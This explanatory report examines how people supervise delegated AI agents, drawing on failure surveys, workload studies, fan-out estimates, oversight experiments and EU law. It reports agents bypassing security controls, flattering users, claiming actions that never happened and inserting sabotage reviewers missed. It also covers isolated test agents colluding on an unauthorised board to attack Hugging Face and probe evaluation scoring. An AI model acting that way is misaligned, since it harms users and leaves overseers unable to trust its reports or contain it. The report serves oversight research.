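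These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure the chance that an agent will fail on a task. Many of the posts aren't about a particular task, and nobody knows how many tasks the same users completed without trouble. The model also found only about two-thirds of the failures that people identified in a test sample. More than half of the posts came from two forums, one for Claude users and one where many people run models on their own computers.

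Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of complaints, while the share for termination and resources rose. Models may have become better at following instructions, and users may have responded by giving them longer jobs, which have more chances to stall. But the shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only because another falls.

### The failures that are hardest to notice

Reddit posts can't show how many users have experienced a given failure, so Mittal and colleagues ran a second study in July and August 2026 with 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents. Nearly half worked in software engineering and about a third in research. Each participant read short scenarios covering five of the 23 failure types. They reported whether each had happened to them, then rated on five-point scales how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

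Most participants had experienced the social failures. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, and 13 of 17 had seen one express too much confidence. Far fewer had seen an agent bypass a security control (5 of 17) or expose private information (1 of 14), but participants rated those two failures the most severe, at 4.24 and 4.14. They gave the lowest severity ratings to agents misdescribing their own tools (1.83), asking for unnecessary confirmation (1.93) and stopping too early (2.35).

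Participants generally expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.61, where −1 would mean one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Failures ranked both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, giving subagents too much authority, and reporting actions that never happened.

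Part of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity. Participants who had never experienced a failure but found it plausible rated it about 0.6 points more serious and 0.5 points harder to notice than those who had experienced it. Most ratings of a rare failure come from people who are only imagining it, which makes it seem more serious and harder to notice. Hidden failures may also be more common than they seem, since people can report only the ones they noticed.

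The finding still matters for spot checks, in which a user looks at a sample of the work. In the post about the 15 files, a user who opened three at random would have had a 20% chance of picking the faulty one, and would have had to open 12 to have an 80% chance. They would also have had to recognise the fault, which was that nothing used the new function. No sample of the files would have shown whether the agent had sent private data to an outside service.

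Spot checks are better at finding frequent, visible faults than rare, serious ones. To guard against the serious ones, it makes more sense to check every instance of a few dangerous actions, such as deletions and permission changes, or to block those actions in advance. One participant now reads the full list of changes before saving them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Participants tended to propose tighter permissions for agents that exceeded their authority and manual checks for agents that gave false reports. The most common remedy overall was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term proposals. That may help when the original instructions were vague, but the second most frequent complaint on Reddit was that agents ignored explicit instructions.

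Mittal and colleagues also searched for research on each type of failure. They found 214 relevant items, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops, but only 20 dealt with agents acting on behalf of a user. One type of failure was an agent running without making progress. Of the 17 participants who rated it, 11 had experienced it, but the researchers found only three papers with possible solutions, none of them about delegated work.

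### What people remember when asked

Before participants saw any scenarios, they described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific account of a delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, participants between them reported having experienced all 23. Excessive praise or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

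The failures that people recalled most often were not the ones that the most people had experienced. The number of people in the study who had experienced a failure had a correlation close to zero with how often people recalled it, and also with how often it appeared on Reddit.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of unaided memory. The question probably contributed too, because it asked for one experience, and people are likely to pick a memorable incident over a mild annoyance. Prompts can cause the opposite error, since people who read a vivid description may decide that a vaguely similar event was the same thing. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the experience figures are also rough.

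Self-reports are good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, how users experience them and how much extra work they cause. They don't reliably measure error rates, because people forget minor failures, never see hidden ones and seldom count successes. Severity ratings can also be misleading. Two participants discarded an agent's work, and one of them redid it by hand, yet they rated these failures as slightly serious or not serious at all.

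A single survey also can't establish causes. If people who supervise more AI are more tired, the supervision may be tiring them, or people with heavy workloads may be turning to AI for help.

### Mental fatigue from AI use

This uncertainty about causes affects a widely reported survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, conducted the survey with researchers at the University of California, Riverside. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

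According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of AI users said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". The question covered any such episode, so the figure doesn't measure how many people are fatigued at a given time. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

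Workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Those who had experienced the fatigue reported 39% more major errors than those who hadn't, and more of them intended to quit (34% compared with 25%). Fatigue may well cause errors, but workers reported these errors from memory, and someone who has recently made a bad mistake may be more likely to say they feel overwhelmed.

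The best-known result concerns the number of AI tools people use at the same time. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that AI had increased their productivity, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives these averages:

| AI tools in use at the same time | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One | 3.3 |
| Two | 3.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
| Four or more | 3.7 |

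Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" among people with four or more tools, but their average productivity was still higher than that of people with one tool. These averages come from different groups of people, so they don't show what would happen if someone added a fourth tool.

Press accounts often treat the survey's finding about the number of tools as a limit on agents. The Decoder, for example, uses it to make a claim about multitasking with agents. But a person could use a chatbot, a transcription program and an image generator without using any agents, while Claude Code is one tool that can run 20 subagents at once. The survey therefore doesn't estimate how many agents one person can supervise at once.

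The findings on oversight don't apply directly to agents either. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with an agent completing administrative tasks. Delegating a task could therefore be less tiring than working through it with a chatbot, at least if the result needs little checking.

Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. Burnout is chronic emotional exhaustion, whereas the researchers describe the fatigue from AI as an acute mental strain that goes away after a break. The lower scores suggest that AI can make work easier when it removes tedious tasks, though people with many such tasks may also have jobs that differ in other ways. However, Rogelberg reports that an eight-month study of a 200-person technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley,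 found that AI increased employees' workloads and led to more burnout.

Bedard, a partner at BCG, recommends that companies redesign roles and train employees in planning and prioritising. This may be sensible advice, but BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on introducing AI and could sell them this kind of work.

### Poor work that colleagues have to fix

People who don't check AI-generated work may leave the checking to whoever receives it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. One respondent complained about colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to check them, as if "subcontracting the work to ME". A measure of the sender's output would count such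 a document as a gain but leave out the time the recipient spent on it.

BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and that it made up an estimated 15.4% of the work people received. Fifty-three percent of employees admitted to sending it at least some of the time.

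Each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with, and BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. In a company of 10,000 people, 40% would be affected, so the annual cost would be

$$4{,}000 \times \$186 \times 12 \approx \$8.9 \text{ million}$$

which the company rounds to $9 million.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it doesn't compare workslop with what the same colleagues would have sent without AI. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that people also produce poor work without AI, and that those who send workslop might have sent poor work anyway. The survey also asked about bad AI-generated work but not good AI-generated work, so it can't show whether AI saves or wastes time overall. About 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more capable or intelligent, so Collins suspects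 that some of them answered carelessly.

In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, employees reported that each incident took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If that is right, and AI didn't change the number of incidents, AI added only about 20 of the 116 minutes spent on each one. Its cost to the company of 10,000 employees would then be about $1.5 million a year instead of $9 million. The cost would be higher if AI made poor work more common, which is plausible because AI makes long documents quick to produce.

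BetterUp calls its estimate a minimum, but it also offers its coaching platform as a solution, so it benefits from a high estimate. The survey didn't separate chatbots from agents. It supports the view that unchecked AI work can burden other people, but not the view that delegating to teams of agents makes the problem worse.

### More firms using agents, but no more reporting higher earnings

If agents save time in one place and create work in another, a company's profits may change little. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, which McKinsey, another consultancy, ran in May and June 2026. The survey defined agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves, so its figures on agents exclude ordinary chatbots.

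Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share that were scaling up agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27% to 40% in a year. It stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI also stayed about the same, at 37%, even though 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

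This resembles the pattern in measured output, where developers wrote much more code but released only somewhat more software. However, the flat 37% is weak evidence that agents have failed to raise earnings. The question about earnings covered all uses of AI, and the 37% counts every organisation that reported an effect, however small, so a company whose gains had doubled would count the same in both years.

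The increase in adoption was also too small to change the overall figure much. Large organisations made up about 36% of the sample, so a rise of 13 percentage points among them raised overall adoption by only about 5 points. Even if AI had affected earnings at every new adopter, the overall figure would have risen only from 37% to about 42%.

Executives and senior managers made up 72% of the respondents who described their own use of AI. Among them, 31% reported negative effects such as stress, mental fatigue or too much AI output, compared with 47% of mid-level managers and other employees. The survey may therefore understate the burden on people who have to check the work.

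Only 6% of respondents said their organisation had gained "significant" value from AI and seen an effect of at least 5% on earnings. Tinkoff and colleagues call these organisations high performers and recommend learning from them. In most business functions, high performers were more than three times as likely as other organisations to be scaling up agents. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

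Redesigning workflows may help, but only about one in six of the organisations that did so reported large gains. Fewer than 70 of the 92 high performers had redesigned their workflows, as had about 360, or a quarter, of the 1,429 other respondents. One in six is still better than the 6% in the whole sample, though companies that were already benefiting from AI may also have been more willing to reorganise around it.

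## How supervision changes when agents delegate to agents

The software company that set out to double its output could already finish only as much work as its reviewers could check. When agents start other agents, the person in charge also has to decide which of several running jobs to look at, usually from reports the agents wrote. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined this kind of supervision in control rooms and with robots long before language models existed.

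### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate an industrial process partly because they think human operators are slow or unreliable. They then leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Operators who seldom run the plant themselves lose the skill of running it. But they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge pointed to research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. If a computer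 decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Some users of agents describe the same effects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One stopped examining the system's work after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". These are the impressions of a few people, and the interviews didn't measure skill. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, so that they can still judge an agent's work. That would take up some of the time that delegation saves.

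### How many agents one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) as a way to estimate how many robots one operator could control. A common form of the estimate is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If an agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review, one person can review four other agents while the first one runs. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is therefore 20/5 + 1, or 5. If each review takes 10 minutes, the fan-out falls to 20/10 + 1, or 3.

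This assumes that the agents need attention one after another. If all five start together, they all finish after 20 minutes, and the last one waits another 20 while the person reviews the other four. Reviewing them one at a time staggers their next jobs, but real jobs vary in length, so queues keep forming. Agents also wait when they stop to ask a question and nobody notices.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the estimate. A simple version adds it to the interaction time in the denominator. With 5 minutes of review and an average wait of 5 minutes, the estimate falls from 5 agents to 20/(5 + 5) + 1, or 3. This adjustment is cautious because the person can do useful work on one agent while another waits.

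A bigger problem with applying the formula to language models is that someone has to know when an agent's work has stopped being acceptable. This is fairly obvious when a robot drives into a wall. But a language model agent might run for an hour on a false assumption and return a confident report that takes two minutes to read. The formula would then give a fan-out of 60/2 + 1, or 31, even though the person reading the report missed the error.

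The formula also treats the agents as independent, but when their work is interdependent, each review takes longer as the team grows. Suppose that all the agents are changing the same product, so the person must spend one extra minute comparing each agent's work with that of every other agent. With five agents, each review takes 9 minutes instead of 5, and the fan-out is only about 3.2. Three agents would be manageable, since each review would take 7 minutes and the fan-out would be about 3.9.

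In practice, developers seem to settle near the lower figures. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. One had delegated small, isolated issues across 20 sessions, which fits the idea that independent jobs are easier to supervise. If three is roughly the right number for the others, the formula implies that their agents need one minute of attention for every two minutes they run alone.

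### Experiments with several agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time using Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. The participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

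The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got 16 wrong: 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed an entry in the log that there were three items in the cart, when there were two.

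The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so half is not a typical failure rate. No one did the same tasks one at a time, so the experiment can't show how many errors came from divided attention. It does show that a detailed record and the power to intervene aren't enough to make people notice mistakes.

In a later study with another 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface that the agent was right. Many justified a wrong verdict by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

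Long and colleagues tested a dashboard for supervising several coding agents. It suggested which tasks could run in parallel, kept a summary of each session, and signalled when an agent had finished or needed help. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, one with the dashboard and one without. They had 20 minutes for each project, which had six tasks.

| Measure | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
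|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Developers kept up with more agents and got more done, but didn't feel much better able to steer them. The task counts are also weak evidence of quality. Long and colleagues checked that the reported changes were present in the code, but participants didn't have to review or merge anything, which is much of the work of supervision. Some of the gain may have come from a short video on managing parallel work, which only the dashboard condition included. Six of the eight people who used the dashboard first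 later applied what they had learned from it when working without it.

Dissanayake and colleagues looked more directly at whether people notice errors. Thirty-six participants completed Python programming tasks with a single agent, whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

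The fan-out formula fails when defects are silent, and people missed such defects even when supervising only one agent. None of these three experiments varied the number of agents each person supervised and counted the errors they missed, so they can't show how many language-model agents a person can safely supervise.

### What a chain of delegation adds

So far, this report has described a person directing each agent. When subagents start their own subagents, each delegating agent restates what the person wanted and can change the meaning.

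Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, followed this process in a system that builds teaching software from a teacher's description. The system uses a series of models and fixed rules to expand the description, then plan, generate and check the software. They examined six attempts from three accounts. In the first stage, the system expanded each description into a specification of 11,000 to 12,000 characters. The user's own words made up 2.0% to 7.5% of each specification.

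One teacher asked for a tool to address plagiarism and the use of AI in students' work through fair judgement and individual dialogue. The system classified the request as "retrieval practice" and produced an app that had students recall facts from flashcards, although its title still matched the request. An automatic check of the app's structure and security gave it 95 points, with 60 needed to pass, but could not detect that the teacher had asked for something else.

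Six attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens. The research team included people who had helped develop the system, and they judged for themselves how well each app matched its description. The case is still useful because it shows that meaning was lost between stages, even though each stage produced a plausible version of the previous stage's output.

If every agent in a chain passes on all its access, a subagent that only needs to read one table of sales figures may be able to edit the whole database. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the access that the next task requires, down to particular rows or operations. If an agent at the end of the chain were then tricked or made a mistake, it wouldn't put everything else at risk. They also want the system to cancel permissions along the whole chain if one agent starts to behave suspiciously.

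Delegation between agents also makes it harder to see what happened. The first agent may be unable to see the third agent's work directly, so it relies on the second agent's report. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the second agent check the third agent's work and cryptographically sign its own report. A signature can prove who made the report and that nobody has altered it, but the report may still be false.

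Separate logs can be misleading, as Kadir and colleagues' study shows. All 16 recorded steps had reached an end state, but four of the six attempts produced no usable app. The system also supplied some clarifications itself, almost immediately after receiving the request, but the entries were labelled "clarification answered", which suggests that it had consulted the user.

### Who is responsible for a distant subagent

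Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to arrange a business trip. The assistant delegates the flight booking to a travel company's agent, which delegates the payment to a third agent, and the third agent buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong week. The traveller never chose the third agent and may not know that it exists.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect users to audit subagents this far down the chain. They warn of an "accountability vacuum", in which no participant is clearly responsible for the outcome, and against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame for results they have no real control over.

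They propose a *liability firebreak*, a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against its subagents' failures. In the example, the travel company's agent would either cover the cost of the wrong tickets or ask the traveller to approve the purchase. The system would also keep a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

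The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment with it, so several parts remain untested. An agent has no money of its own, so a company or insurer would have to guarantee its promise. To price that guarantee, they would need to know how often the chain fails and which part is at fault. The best method in Wang and colleagues' tests found the decisive error in only about one in five long records, which suggests that disputes over fault would be common.

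The second choice relies on an agent recognising when it has reached the limit of its authority. An agent that confidently misunderstands its instructions will see no reason to stop. Frequent stops also bring back approval fatigue. If 20 subagents each ask for authority once an hour, the person gets a request every three minutes on average. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and propose asking for more human attention when the stakes or uncertainty are high, and letting routine work continue, which helps only if the system can distinguish these cases from routine work.

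Still, the proposal would create a sensible incentive, because a company that had to pay for its subagents' mistakes would have a reason to use fewer subagents, limit their access and check what they return.

### Four places to put human attention

A person supervising a few agents might be able to review all their work, but with hundreds they have to choose what to review. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight at that scale as a question of which agents deserve scrutiny. Someone designing a workflow also has to decide when to scrutinize them.

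| Where attention goes | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action, before it happens | A clearly dangerous step, such as a deletion | Omissions, poor reasoning, and harm spread over many ordinary steps | Grows with the number of actions |
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood goal, a poor division of work, or excessive access | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and later changes to it | A careful reading and a delay at the start |
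| Work in progress, with power to interrupt | Stalls, loops and early departures from the plan | Mistakes that look like progress, and steps that happen too fast to read | Attention for as long as the agents run |
| The result | Wrong or incomplete work, if the check tests for the right thing | Damage along the way, and work that only appears correct | Grows with the amount of output |

Approving each action is the only one of the four that can stop a particular harmful step with certainty, if the person is paying attention. Users accept 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, so many probably aren't paying attention. That is a reason to save these requests for the few actions that are hard to undo, especially as users expect the most severe failures to be among the hardest to notice.

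A plan is shorter than the work it leads to, and it is easy to correct because the agents haven't done anything yet. Long and colleagues' dashboard, for example, could warn a developer that two tasks would change the same file and should run one after the other. Participants rated their understanding of how tasks depended on one another at 5.50 out of 7 with the dashboard and 3.44 without it. But a sound plan can give people too much confidence in how an agent carries it out. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the display that most emphasized the agent's overall process.

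Monitoring can catch an error before other agents build on it, but people can't read everything that agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. One agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read, and three agents together write about 19 to 26 times faster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that watching in real time often demands more than users can manage. In Long and colleagues' interviews, developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that need an immediate response.

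A supervisor who notices an error may still not know what to do about it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that failed to open a file because it used the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later, the agent read a file that contained a setup step and reported that the step was missing. A person who saw the first mistake could have taken over, checked the agent's later claims more carefully, or let it continue. The paper treats this decision as a tradeoff between productive work and the effort of checking, and also considers when to hand control back to the agent. The right choice depends partly on whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

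Checking the result lets agents work without interruption, and it is the only one of the four that covers what the person will use. But it comes too late to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a customer's record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the important change. Reviewers can also miss deliberate damage. In an experiment with more than 100 developers, cited by Long and colleagues, 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitoring system warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

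How much of the agents' work people need to check depends on more than the agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system may have given better signals about which of its results were doubtful.

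Developers already combine several of these approaches. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers planned work with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the results. They also set rules and limits before giving the agent any task, which requires attention once instead of every time. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but code that passes can still contain silent defects like those Dissanayake and colleagues describe.

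For most jobs, a reasonable arrangement would combine limits set in advance, a careful review of the plan, approval for the few actions that can't be undone, and a check of the result against something the agents did not write. People would watch work in progress only when an automatic signal, such as an unusually long delay, prompted them to. The evidence supports the individual parts better than the whole, since none of the experiments here compared such combinations.

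### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

All four approaches usually look at one agent, plan or result at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that checking them individually can't establish that the group of agents is safe. They work for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote their report with support from the Australian government.

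Reid and colleagues give an example of what they call a cascading reliability failure. In a company, one agent processes new employees, another sets up their computer access and a third arranges their pay. Each might pass its own tests. But if the first agent records the wrong job title, the second may grant access to confidential files and the third may set the wrong salary, even though both correctly followed the information they received.

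They describe five other ways in which a group can fail:

- Agents may misread one another, lose information or get stuck in a conversation that goes nowhere.
- Agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input.
- Agents may adopt one another's mistakes and take their agreement as confirmation.
- An agent may wrongly assume that another one knows something or will act in a certain way.
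- Agents may pursue reasonable goals that conflict, for example when one tries to finish quickly and another tries to save money.

Earlier evidence makes several of these failures plausible. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, agents often agreed on a wrong answer, and CooperBench found pairs of coding agents working from incompatible assumptions. Reid and colleagues describe ways to analyse how likely each failure is, but they don't assess how harmful it would be, because that depends on how an organisation uses its agents. They recommend testing the agents together in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing more contact with real work, and having people deliberately try to make the group fail.

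Testing every combination is impossible for a large group. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and 1,200 agents form about 719,000, not counting larger combinations. An organisation can reduce the number of combinations to test by preventing most agents from communicating. It can then assess each agent more or less on its own, but only if the separation holds.

It did not hold in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its agents could carry out computer attacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According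 to METR, they seemed to want mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An assessment of each agent alone, based on the assumption that the agents couldn't communicate, would have left out the message board. It could have measured what one agent could do, but not what hundreds could do by sharing what they found. The people in charge were also slow to learn what had happened. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

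This was a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often a team of office agents would do anything similar. But it is strong evidence that isolation depends on the whole system, and that somebody needs to check it while the system runs. Useful signals might include the total traffic between agents, any channel that the designers didn't create, and many agents contacting the same outside service. A supervisor who reads one agent's record at a time could miss all three.

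### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether Article 14 covers an agent depends mainly on how it is used. An agent that fixes a company's website would normally not be covered.

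Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect unexpected behaviour
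- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Other articles support this duty. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

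If an orchestrator ranks job applicants and has subagents read the applications, its overseer would need to understand why a subagent rejected someone, and the final rankings might not be enough to explain that. A stop button that halted the orchestrator but not its subagents would hardly bring the system to a safe stop. But Article 14 doesn't mention chains of delegation or specify how many agents one person may oversee. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue more broadly that rules of this kind assume oversight is feasible but don't closely examine what it looks like in practice.

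These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that this law took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates for the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

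Guidance specific to agents is available sooner but is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do and access, to divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and to decide in advance which steps need human approval, such as irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily because it has worked before, and recommends checking whether human oversight is effective.
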